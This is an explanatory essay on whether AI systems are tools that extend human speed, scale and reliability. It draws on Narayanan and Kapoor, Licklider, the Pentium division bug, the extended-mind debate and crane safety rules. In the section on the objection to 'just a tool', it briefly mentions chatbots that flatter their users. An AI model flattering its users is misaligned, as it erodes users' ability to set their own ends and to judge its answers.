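# Are AI systems best understood as tools that extend human speed, scale and reliability?

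## What it means to call AI a tool that extends human limits

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work that normally requires human perception, judgement or language. Weather services use them to forecast storms, hospitals to read scans, and programmers to write code. Most of these systems are models that a training procedure fits to large amounts of data, so nobody writes their rules by hand.

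In the instrumental view of AI, these systems are tools. People set the ends, and the system extends what they can do towards them, as a calculator extends arithmetic and a crane extends lifting. The expected gains are speed, scale and reliability, meaning that work goes faster, one person can do more of it, and it contains fewer mistakes. Most organisations already talk this way. In *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, Crul (2023) points to companies that ask which AI tools to bring into their workflows and governments that ask which uses to permit. Both take for granted that the purposes will be their own.

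### Three claims in one

The best-known recent defence of something like this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue against the picture of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent (far more capable than people at nearly everything).

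"AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". This combines a description (AI is a tool), a forecast (people can stay in control of it) and a recommendation (they should).

The description, the forecast and the recommendation each need different evidence. Testing the description means looking at what present systems do and who chooses the goals. The forecast needs trends and an explanation of what drives them. A correct description is not enough to support it, because a system that is plainly a tool today may have successors that are not. The recommendation could be right even if both the description and the forecast are wrong. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control has, if anything, a stronger reason to build only the kind that stays under it. The main practical reason to keep the claims separate is that a defender who loses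 an argument about the forecast can otherwise switch to the recommendation without anybody noticing.

A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restates the core argument that a long causal chain runs from a gain in AI capability to an effect on society. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI systems, not when they develop them, so people have many points at which to intervene. The guide calls this a very weak claim, almost a tautology, and "as much a prescription as a prediction". It adds that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view much, because its slow timeline depends on adoption rather than on a limit to what AI can do.

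All of that could be right even if the instrumental view is wrong about a particular system. Electricity is a normal technology, but nobody would call a power grid somebody's tool in the way a calculator is. The relevant forecast here is narrower. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control in a world with advanced AI, and they expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of ordinary jobs. In the guide, they add that such control does not seem particularly hard to achieve. That claim is hardest to defend for agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

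### Where the view comes from

The idea of dividing work between people and thinking machines is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In March 1951, ten psychologists gave a US government board a report on air-traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). To advise on which jobs should go to people and which to machines, they wrote eleven short statements about what each does better. They judged computers better at fast, accurate deduction and people better at induction, which no machine could then do. Engineers who took the Fitts list literally automated whatever the machine did better and left the rest to the operator, though the psychologists had warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would one day build.

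Later critics objected that using a machine's strength to make up for a human weakness also changes the job, and that the changed job has weaknesses of its own. The report's foreword already contained a good example. It records the view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines", and adds that readers may question this and that research could settle it. If the view is right, having a person watch while the machine works gives the person a job that people do badly.

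In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He was the only subject and knew that the sample was inadequate. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he proposed giving such clerical work to computers while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

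Licklider did not regard this as mere extension, however. He used "mechanically extended man", a phrase borrowed from an earlier writer, to describe how people had used machines in the past. The operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, and the machine extended his arm or eye. Licklider wanted a closer partnership, in which the computer would also find flaws in a person's reasoning and help to formulate the problem. He also described the reverse case, in which designers had meant to automate a system fully and the remaining operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. So a machine is not necessarily a tool just because a person is part of the system.

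Licklider was far more guarded about the future than most people who cite him as a forerunner of the instrumental view. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and guessed that the period of partnership could last 10 years or 500. He thus accepted the description above for an interim of unknown length, but did not make the long-range forecast.

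Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, made the optimistic case most fully in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted people to understand complex situations faster and better, and to solve problems that had seemed insoluble. He imagined an architect whose computer "clerk" calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect then decides what to do about it.

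Engelbart listed four means by which people extend their abilities: artifacts, language, methods of working, and training. He thought the thing to improve was a trained person together with their artifacts, language, and methods, so a new machine might not extend an untrained person's abilities at all. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly insist that human ability includes the mastery of tools, including AI. A contest between an AI system and a person without tools is therefore not very informative. They predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections.

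### Three ways to extend an ability

In *Extending Ourselves*, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2004) distinguishes several kinds of extension. He draws a parallel between scientific instruments, which widen people's access to the physical world, and computational methods such as simulation, which widen their ability to model it mathematically.

Extrapolation carries an existing ability further, as an optical telescope does for the eye. Conversion puts something into a form that a different sense can take in: a sonar display turns echoes into a picture. Augmentation, in Humphreys's strict sense, gives access to something that no human sense detects at all, as a compass does with a magnetic field. (Engelbart used the same word for every kind of improvement.)

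A calculator extrapolates, and a program that draws a graph from a table of figures converts. It is less clear whether computers ever augment in the strict sense. Alvarado, in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, notes that new notations such as the calculus, and new ways of summarising such as the average, opened up knowledge that people could not reach before. He suggests that neural networks (models built from many simple connected units) may hold something comparable, though in a form that people have trouble reading.

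The distinction affects how people can find errors. A person can in principle redo an extrapolated task slowly, and can often compare a converted signal with the original. With augmentation, people have no unaided ability to compare the output with, so they have to check it with other instruments or wait to see what happens. Alvarado also notes that good reasons to trust an established method do not automatically apply to a new technology derived from it. Calling something an extension does not imply that it succeeds. A false model is as much an attempt to extend knowledge as a true one, but it leads people further into error.

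### Speed, scale and reliability are separate limits

Speed here means how quickly someone gets from a question to a usable answer. Licklider's example of a battle commander shows how easily people measure the wrong part of that process. The commander formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until next week for the computer to assemble the program in 5 minutes and calculate the answer in 47 seconds. By then, the battle is over. A similar problem arises now when an AI system produces a draft in seconds but someone needs an afternoon to verify it.

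Scale is the amount of work that one person or organisation can handle. Reliability is how consistently the work comes out right, including when conditions change, and how well it avoids severe failures. A tool can extend one of these and worsen another, usually when it extends scale. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of job applications. Employers used to reject qualified women and minority candidates one at a time, with a person making each decision, but software can reject them in bulk.

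In an invented example, a recruiter reads 40 applications a day and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, turning away 2 good candidates. A program that reads 10,000 a day and wrongly rejects 1 per cent turns away 100. The program is five times as reliable on each application, yet it turns away fifty times as many good candidates a day. Its errors are also likely to be correlated, because the same program fails on the same kind of candidate. Someone whom one recruiter misjudges can try another firm, but someone whom the program misjudges is likely to be rejected again if the other firm uses it too.

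A faster machine can't overcome every human limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides that shares its title with the essay, Narayanan sorts human limits by their source. In chess the limit is computation, in medical research it is missing knowledge, and in writing it is intrinsic to the task. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. The categories are rough, and people can disagree about where a given task belongs, but they help readers avoid the common mistake of expecting computers to make the same large gains on other limits that they have made on computational ones.

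### Capability is not reliability

Capability is what a system can do in at least some attempts. Testers usually report it as average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Narayanan uses the bar exam to show what such a figure leaves out. AI can pass the exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

An average score can mislead even when the test uses the right questions. Two systems that each get 90 per cent of answers right will get the same score on a benchmark run once, even if one is much more predictable. Suppose the first always fails on the same ten tasks in every hundred. Users soon learn to do those tasks themselves. If the second fails at random, users can't count on it for any task, and its chance of getting the same task right five times in a row is only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

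*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared models from 24 months of development and found that overall reliability had improved only a little while capability had advanced much further. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service work, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Larger models tended to be safer, more robust to changed conditions and better calibrated, with stated confidence closer to how often they were right, but they were often less consistent from one run to the next. Models that reason step by step before answering were generally more reliable, though their reliability also lagged behind their accuracy.

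The study dates from February 2026, so it does not show how models released since then behave. Its more lasting lesson is that a higher capability score is weak evidence of reliability, and that buyers who need reliability have to ask for it separately.

### Reliance, trust and when to check

Relying on a system means acting on its output without redoing the work. Philosophers often reserve the word "trust" for relying on someone who bears responsibility and can let us down. It would be odd, for example, to feel betrayed by a broken calculator. If AI systems are tools, then trust in this sense applies to the people who build, test and deploy them, and the question about the system itself is whether relying on it is justified. Alvarado allows at most a limited exception. He holds that if people are to trust AI at all, they should trust it only as a source of knowledge, and he leaves open whether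 it deserves even that.

A little arithmetic shows when reliance without checking makes sense. Suppose that an output is wrong with probability p, that an error which slips through costs L, and that a check costs c and catches every error. Leaving the output unchecked costs p × L on average, and checking it costs c. So one should check when

p × L > c.

Suppose an error costs 5,000 dollars and a check costs 30 dollars. If the system errs 2 per cent of the time, the expected loss without a check is 100 dollars, so checking is worthwhile. If it errs 0.2 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 10 dollars, and checking wastes 20 dollars on average. The break-even error rate is the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error, which here is 0.6 per cent.

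Applying the rule requires an estimate of p, which takes work to obtain. As a rule of thumb, if a system completes n trials without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3 divided by n. Showing that a system is under the 0.6 per cent threshold therefore takes about 500 error-free trials. If an error costs 500,000 dollars, the threshold drops to 0.006 per cent and the number of trials rises to 50,000. The trials must also resemble the real work, because the measured error rate may no longer apply under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the data in training and testing.

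Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only a share d of them, the condition becomes d × p × L > c, and in the 2 per cent example the check is worth doing only if it catches more than 30 per cent of errors. A tired reviewer may not catch that many, especially given automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence.

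A system that could flag its own doubtful answers would considerably reduce the combined cost of checking and errors. Suppose that 1,000 outputs contain 5 errors, each again costing 5,000 dollars. Checking everything costs 30,000 dollars, and checking nothing costs 25,000 in losses. If the system flags 100 outputs, including 4 of the 5 errors, checking only those costs 3,000 dollars and the missed error costs 5,000, for a total of 8,000. Calibration alone does not give a system this ability. A model that reports 99.5 per cent confidence in each of the 1,000 answers is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help identify the five wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately, and warns that better calibration does not guarantee it.

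The second condition is that running the tool and checking its output must cost less than doing the work unaided. If a job costs 60 dollars by hand, and the tool costs 5 dollars to run and 30 to check, the saving is 25 dollars. But if the only way to check the output is to do the job again, the total is 65 dollars, which is more than the job costs by hand. The tool might still be worth using as a second opinion where people make expensive mistakes, but the gain would be in reliability rather than speed.

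### The objection to "just a tool"

Some critics think that framing AI as a tool does harm. Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, grants that AI is a tool but objects to the claim that usually follows, that all that matters is how one uses it. He compares AI to cars. Seat belts save lives however well people drive, fuel use damages the climate, and American cities have been rebuilt around driving to the point where people can hardly walk in them. None of this depends on how an individual chooses to drive. Even a hammer requires timber, mines and laws about the treatment of workers. People who speak only of use leave out who makes AI, how it harms others and who profits.

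Elavsky also argues that tools shape their users. A chair leads people to sit still and face forward, and he thinks the design of AI pushes people much harder, towards depending on it.

Much of this is true, but little of it counts against the instrumental view. Calling something a tool need not excuse anyone from responsibility. Crul traces the tool metaphor back to Aristotle, for whom a natural thing has its principle of movement in itself, while an artefact has its origin in a maker. On that account, when we call something a tool, we should ask about its maker. Cars are clearly tools, and lawmakers regulate the companies that build them. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis also allows for harms, and they expect AI to bring the usual ills of technology under capitalism, including inequality. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, observes that their argument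 does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

The point about users is harder to dismiss. The instrumental view requires that people set the ends. If a system changes what its users want, or makes them unable to do without it, then they set the ends in a thinner sense than before. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list AI companions, and the damage done by chatbots that flatter their users, among the effects that took most observers by surprise. This does not refute the description in general, but it does mean that one has to establish it system by system, with four questions:

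1. Which limit does the system extend (speed, scale or reliability), and does it make another one worse?
2. What justifies relying on it: an understanding of how it works, a record of results, or only a good average on a test?
3. Who checks the output, at what cost, and with what chance of catching an error?
4. How does it fail: rarely or often, visibly or silently, one case at a time or in many places at once?

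## The calculator: reliance on results nobody checks

Hardly anyone who splits a restaurant bill on a calculator does the sum again on paper. The calculator is the easiest case for the instrumental view because it makes arithmetic faster and more reliable, and the user clearly decides what it is used for. It is less obvious why people are justified in not checking the result, and most of the reasons do not apply to the AI systems that people now compare with calculators.

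Arithmetic has an exact specification. The product of 48 and 52 is 2,496, and everyone agrees that any other answer is wrong. The procedure is also known, and anyone with enough time could carry it out on paper. The same keys give the same answer every time, so a test that a calculator passed yesterday is still evidence that it works today. The makers can also state the limits in advance. An eight-digit display cannot show a whole number above 99,999,999, and the machine rounds whatever does not fit.

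Few users could say how their calculator divides. They rely on other people who do know and who have looked for mistakes.

A calculator's reliability doesn't help someone who enters the wrong calculation. A person who means 48 × 52 but types 48 × 520 gets 24,960, which is the correct answer to what they typed. The easiest way to catch the mistake is a rough estimate (50 × 50 is 2,500), but estimating takes some of the skill that the calculator was supposed to make unnecessary.

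### A limit that engineers can state in advance

Most computers store fractions in binary floating point, a version of scientific notation with a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. One tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the computer stores a number very close to it. In the common 64-bit format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 goes like this:

- 0.1 becomes 0.10000000000000000555…
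- 0.2 becomes 0.20000000000000001110…
- the sum, after rounding, is 0.30000000000000004441…

A program that prints 17 digits therefore shows 0.30000000000000004. This looks like a mistake, but it follows from the rules. The IEEE 754 standard of 1985 requires the result of a basic operation to be accurate to the last bit that the format can hold, and this result is. Programmers who know the rule avoid testing whether a sum equals exactly 0.3, and they often count money in whole cents. (Many pocket calculators work in decimal and give 0.3.)

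By the same rule, 4.1 − 1.1 comes out as 2.9999999999999996 instead of 3. The difference hardly ever matters, though it could on one processor in 1994.

### Five wrong entries in a table

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993. It divided about twice as fast as its predecessor, the 486, because it used a method called SRT, named after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. Ordinary long division requires each digit of the answer to be exactly right before the next step. SRT allows negative digits, so the next digit can correct one that is slightly too big.

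Suppose we divide 2,856 by 102 in decimal and choose 3 as the first digit, when it should be 2. Subtracting 306 from 285 leaves −21, and bringing down the 6 gives −204. The next digit is then −2, which leaves no remainder. The answer is 30 − 2, or 28, which is correct.

The Pentium did this in base four, with digits from −2 to 2. It looked up each digit in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0.

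SRT can't correct an error that large, although many people at the time thought it could. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows why. The digits still to come can account for at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3 times the divisor, so the remainder must never exceed that. If the remainder is just under the limit and the table gives 0 instead of 2, nothing is subtracted. The next step multiplies the remainder by four, to roughly ten times the divisor, and the later digits can't represent a remainder that large.

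Tim Coe, an engineer who designed floating-point circuits at another company, found the worst known example:

- correct: 4195835 ÷ 3145727 = 1.333820449…
- flawed Pentium: 4195835 ÷ 3145727 = 1.333739068…

Working through the steps by hand shows that the first eight base-four digits are correct and the ninth is 0 where it should be 2, so the two answers first differ at the fifth figure. Multiplying the flawed answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

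Although 5 of the 2,048 entries are bad, only about one division in 9 billion goes wrong for randomly chosen numbers. Edelman proved that a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and then only if the divisor has six 1s in a row at particular places in its binary form.

### How one user noticed

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, was counting prime numbers and adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). To check his results, he had his program recalculate values that others had published and compute each reciprocal by two methods (Nicely, 2011, *Pentium FDIV flaw*). In June 1994, one of his totals disagreed with the published figure.

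He spent months looking for the cause in his own program. He found a real fault in his compiler, the software that turned his code into machine instructions, and blamed that for some time. In October a new discrepancy appeared between a Pentium and a 486, and he traced it to a single division, 1 ÷ 824633702441. To rule out other causes, he repeated the division in another programming language, in a spreadsheet, on a colleague's Pentium computer from a different manufacturer, and finally on a machine on display in an office-supply shop. The error appeared every time, and it disappeared when he switched off the floating-point unit.

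Intel's own testers had found the fault some months earlier and considered it trivial. Nicely asked Intel's technical support about it but got no real answer, so on 30 October he emailed people who were likely to have access to other Pentiums. The trade press reported the fault a week later.

The fault was repeatable, so anyone who had read about it could reproduce it in a spreadsheet within a minute, which made it very hard for Intel to play down. But repeating a calculation on the same chip would never have exposed the fault, because the same wrong answer came back each time. The chip also gave no warning. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, thought this was the most worrying feature, since most other hardware and software failures at least crash the machine.

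### Once in 27,000 years, or every 24 days

Intel estimated that an average spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days. Both estimates concerned the same five table entries.

Intel assumed random numbers and 1,000 divisions a day. At one error in 9 billion divisions, that is one error in 9 million days. (Nine million calendar days is nearer 25,000 years, but little depends on this.)

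IBM objected that the numbers in spreadsheets are not random. Subtractions such as 4.1 − 1.1 produce values just below a whole number, and these are the divisors that can trigger the error. IBM reckoned that 1 divisor in 1,000 was at risk and that 1 numerator in 100,000 would then trigger the error, or one error in 100 million divisions. It also assumed that a spreadsheet performs about 5,000 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day, or roughly 4.2 million divisions a day.

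IBM estimated that an error in a single division was about 90 times more likely than Intel did, and that people did about 4,200 times as many divisions a day. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how many divisions people do. With IBM's odds and Intel's 1,000 divisions a day, an error would turn up about once in 270 years.

IBM's count is the weakest number in the dispute. Gwennap notes that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, which will come out right if they did before. IBM also sold a competing processor. But IBM's point about non-random numbers was sound. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, called such values "bruised integers". According to the Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, he found error rates from one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for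 the most vulnerable applications.

The difference in error rates affects whether a check is worth its cost. At one error in 9 billion divisions, a one-cent check pays only if a mistake would cost more than $90 million. At one in 3,000, it pays if a mistake would cost more than $30. The rates differ only because people feed different numbers into the same chip, which is distribution shift in a machine that does no learning.

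The practical evidence favours Intel. According to Nicely, about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without reporting the error. His workplace left two flawed machines in public use and offered a reward to anyone who encountered the fault in ordinary work, and in five years nobody claimed it. Engineers had more reason to worry, because Gwennap estimated that a program doing 100 million high-precision divisions a day would produce a wrong result about every three months.

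Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy, which infuriated the rest. IBM suspended its Pentium sales on 12 December. The following week Intel offered everyone a replacement, at a cost of 475 million dollars, more than five times what Nicely thought the fault warranted.

### What a known procedure makes possible

Knowing the procedure let people find out exactly what was wrong, how bad it could get and how to fix it, although that knowledge had not prevented the fault.

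Coe used a list of failed divisions to work out which table entries were faulty, without seeing Intel's design. Edelman proved that if both numbers are scaled to lie between 1 and 2, the error can never exceed 0.00005. Programmers could work around the fault before new chips arrived. Their software checked each divisor for the pattern that could trigger the error and, when the pattern appeared, multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This made the divisor safe without changing the quotient.

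Fixing the chip required only a new table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an examination of the circuit under a microscope, found that Intel had filled every unused entry in the new table with 2, which also made the circuit simpler. It also found that the original table had 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and traced them to a wrong boundary in the mathematics. Intel had blamed a script that dropped entries while copying the table. Thirty years later, people can still dispute the cause of the mistake, although it is settled which entries were wrong.

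Knowing the procedure also helps testers decide where to look. By the rule of thumb for error-free trials, showing that a chip is better than the flawed Pentium would take some 27 billion random divisions. Edelman describes a test by the mathematician William Kahan that concentrates on values near the boundaries of the table, where mistakes are most likely. But this knowledge can also mislead testers. Pratt observed that engineers who believe a table entry is unreachable will not write a test for it.

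The Pentium's division bug came from five table entries that should have been 2. When a language model gives a wrong answer, its developers can retrain it and measure how often it now fails, but they have no specification for what each of its internal numbers should be. Nobody can prove that the model's remaining errors are small, as Edelman did for the Pentium's division errors.

The affair led Nicely to advise people to do a calculation in two entirely different ways and compare the results whenever somebody's life or well-being depends on it. In the years that followed, he came across more than fifty other machine errors, mostly from faulty memory and disks. In several cases, the only sign of an error was that a second machine gave a different answer.

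### When an aid becomes part of someone's thinking

Some philosophers would say that a calculator can be more than a tool. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can extend beyond the body. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to write down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another person would recall it. They conclude that Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook.

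Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind only if he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and endorses what he finds there without stopping to ask whether it is true. Clark and Chalmers also consider requiring that he consciously accepted the information at some point, but they are less sure this is necessary.

These conditions concern beliefs. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates them from another part of the argument, which concerns processing. In her example, a person always carries a calculator clipped on and consistently uses it. The calculator may be part of that person's system for thinking even though it stores none of their beliefs.

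Language models fit the conditions badly. They are easy to reach, since many people have one on their phone all day, but automatic endorsement is a problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which models put their confidence at 80 to 100 per cent whether or not they were right. Newer models may do better, but a user who cannot tell good answers from bad ones by how they sound has to check them. Margondai and colleagues conclude that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it, as one would a reference book.

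Clark and Chalmers were asking what makes something part of a person's mind, and a mind can be wrong. Otto's notebook, for example, may contain the wrong address. A student who believes everything a chatbot tells her endorses it automatically, so she may meet their condition of automatic endorsement even though a careful user fails it. In *The AI extended student mind*, a philosophy teacher describes students who call ChatGPT an extension of their minds. They may be right, and if so, an aid can be part of someone's thinking without deserving the reliance placed on it, and the extended mind thesis cannot settle whether reliance is justified.

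Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, are more optimistic about the fit. They see a convergence between the extended mind and language models that retrieve outside documents before answering. Such documents improve the model's material, but the user still has to decide whether to believe the answer.

In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed a looser category, "AI extenders", which Margondai and colleagues prefer. A person can check an extender's output, rather than endorse it automatically, and still count as extended by it. The category also highlights that AI systems, unlike notebooks, are capable and adapt to their users. As a result, the person's unaided ability may weaken, they may come to depend on the system, and whoever controls it may use it to manipulate them.

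Suppose someone solves 60 problems out of 100 alone and 90 with an AI system. A year later she still solves 90 with it, but only 45 without it. The system still extends what she can do, and a test of the two together would show no change. She would find out what she had lost only when the system was unavailable, or when it made a mistake she would once have caught.

### Enhancing, replacing and displacing a skill

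Whether this happens depends on the person as well as the machine. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) defines AI as any relationship in which a machine appears to do some of a person's mental work, which is broad enough to include using a calculator. Guest then classifies these relationships by their effect on the person's skill. Enhancement improves it, as an abacus can improve arithmetic; replacement leaves it unchanged; and displacement damages it or prevents it from developing.

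The same calculator can do several of these, depending on who uses it. For an adult who can already add, Guest's table lists it as replacement, though the text leans towards enhancement because the adult saves time and loses no skill. For a child who knows the number symbols but has not learned to add, it is mostly displacement. The child gets answers without learning what addition is, and is stuck when a number does not fit on the display. She is also less likely to notice that 24,960 is too large to be the answer to 48 × 52.

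Researchers have tested this fear in schools for decades. In a 1986 meta-analysis, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies, mostly comparing pupils who used calculators in mathematics lessons with pupils who did not. Calculators used alongside ordinary teaching improved the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except fourth (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. In 2003 Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies and found gains in calculation and problem-solving when pupils used calculators in both lessons and tests. When pupils took the tests without calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no harm to their skills.

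Margondai and colleagues summarise the two meta-analyses as showing that calculators improved skills rather than eroding them. That summary is fair, but it omits the fourth-grade result, which fits Guest's account best, and how much the results depended on the teaching. The pupils in these studies were still learning arithmetic in class, and a teacher decided when they could use calculators.

The results apply only partly to AI. They show that handing over a step need not weaken a person's understanding of it, so it is wrong to claim that tools in general make people stupid. But a calculator leaves the pupil to decide which sum to do and what the answer means, whereas a chatbot can take the whole problem and return a finished solution. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might break the earlier pattern for this reason, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support so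 far. The early evidence of lost skill among doctors is also contested.

The closest parallel to the calculator studies is an experiment that Guest cites, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024), with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot interface to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without it. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17 per cent worse. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. Their practice scores rose even more, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

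## The crane: rated limits, inspection and a trained operator

A crane operator can lift a ten-tonne concrete panel that no gang of workers could lift by hand. The crane extends strength as a calculator extends arithmetic, and the operator decides where the panel goes. But unlike a calculator, which gives the same correct answer each time it repeats a sum, a crane can hold a load safely and then fall over with it a few seconds later.

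A mobile crane is a lever. Its own weight pulls down on one side of a tipping line, such as the edge of its tracks, and the load pulls down on the other. *Preventing Worker Injuries and Deaths from Mobile Crane Tip-Over, Boom Collapse* (2006), a safety alert from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), explains that the crane stays upright only while its leverage exceeds the load's. Leverage is weight multiplied by distance from the tipping line, so the load's weight alone doesn't determine whether the crane will tip.

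### How a load chart works

Suppose a crane has a limit of 50 tonne-metres (tonnes multiplied by metres from the tipping line), and ignore the weight of the boom, the long arm that carries the load. The heaviest permitted load is then 50 divided by the distance:

- at 5 metres, 10 tonnes
- at 10 metres, 5 tonnes
- at 20 metres, 2.5 tonnes

The hook and slings count as part of the load. If they weigh half a tonne, the crane can lift only 4.5 tonnes of goods at 10 metres.

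The distance also changes during the lift. Take a 20-metre boom whose foot is at the tipping line. At 60 degrees to the ground, it holds a 4-tonne load 10 metres out, which uses 40 of the 50 tonne-metres. If the operator lowers the boom to about 51 degrees, the load moves out to 12.5 metres and reaches the limit.

The limit includes a safety margin. For cranes on tracks, a long-standing US rule caps the rated load at 75 per cent of the load that would tip the machine. The crane in the example would therefore tip at about 67 tonne-metres. The 4-tonne load would reach that point with the boom at about 34 degrees.

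A load chart lists the maximum load for each crane configuration the manufacturer permits. The figures don't follow a single formula, because a load held close to the crane may break the boom before it tips the machine. They also assume ideal conditions, and NIOSH warns that lifts above 85 to 90 per cent of the rated load leave little margin for wind, soft ground or sudden movement.

Many modern cranes have a load-moment indicator, a computer that monitors the lift and shows the operator how close the lift is to the limit. Some versions, called limiters, stop the hoist when the load reaches a set point. These devices need regular maintenance and recertification. NIOSH says they do not replace the chart and cannot by themselves ensure a safe lift.

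### What the rules require of people

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) places many requirements on the people around a crane on a construction site. OSHA's *Operation*, the part of the standard on operating a crane, requires the load chart to be in the cab. If the chart exists only on a screen and the screen fails, the operator must stop or shut down safely. Nobody may lift more than the rated load, and an employer may not require an operator to do so.

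OSHA also requires the operator to verify the load's weight in one of two ways. The first is to get the weight from a reliable source, such as the load's manufacturer, or to calculate it. The second is to begin lifting and read the crane's instruments. If they show more than 75 per cent of the rated load at the longest distance the lift will reach, the operator must stop and confirm the weight independently by the first method. In the example, a lift that goes out to 10 metres has a rated load of 5 tonnes, so the operator would have to stop at a reading of 4 tonnes.

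Inspection provides evidence about the condition of a particular crane. OSHA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide for the Final Rule for Cranes and Derricks* (2014) describes inspections every shift, month and year. It tells employers who hire a crane not to rely on the owner's word that the crane meets the standard. They can ask for the latest monthly and annual inspection reports, and if the owner has none, they must carry out an annual inspection before using the crane.

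The federal certification requirement came later. In 2006, according to NIOSH, federal law did not require crane operators to be licensed or certified, though 12 states required a licence. OSHA's 2010 standard required certification by November 2014, a deadline the agency postponed to 2017 and then to 2018. Employers must now also assess each operator on the equipment they will use, because a certificate shows general competence and cranes differ.

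A trained operator can refuse a lift. Under the 2010 rule, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, work can then resume only after a qualified person finds no hazard or confirms that the hazard has been corrected. Anyone on the site who notices a danger must give the stop signal, and the operator must obey it.

NIOSH recommends that an engineer who specialises in lifting write a plan for any lift with little room for error. These "critical lifts" include lifts at 70 to 90 per cent of capacity, lifts that use two or more cranes on one load, and lifts that carry people. The plan should use measured rather than calculated weights and allow for wind and ground conditions.

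### What accident studies find

NIOSH cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of tip-overs happen because operators exceed the crane's capacity. A load chart can prevent this kind of accident, but most deaths in crane accidents happen in other ways.

A conference presentation in the online safety library eLCOSH (2010) reported 632 crane-related deaths in US construction between 1992 and 2006. Contact with overhead power lines, which can happen even when a crane is well within its rated load, killed 157 people. Moving or falling loads killed 132. Collapsing cranes killed 89 and falling booms 64, together about a quarter of the total.

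The victims of crane accidents are often people who had no control over the crane. *Crane Accidents 1997* (Yow, Rooth and Fry, 2000) examined 158 accidents in California over three years. Thirteen people died, and only one of them was a crane operator. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal Occupational Injuries Involving Cranes* (2019) recorded 297 deaths across US industries from 2011 to 2017, and the victim was operating the crane in only 22 per cent of them.

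A thesis at the University of Texas, *An analytical study of critical factors of lift planning*, attributes 651 of 701 accidents (92.9 per cent) to human intervention and 50 to mechanical faults. "Human intervention" includes the people who plan the lift, attach the load and give signals, so the figure does not show that the operator is the weak part of the system. Jim Wiethorn, a forensic engineer who has investigated hundreds of crane accidents, told the engineers' society NSPE that he always used to hear people blame "operator error", although a lift involves more people than the operator.

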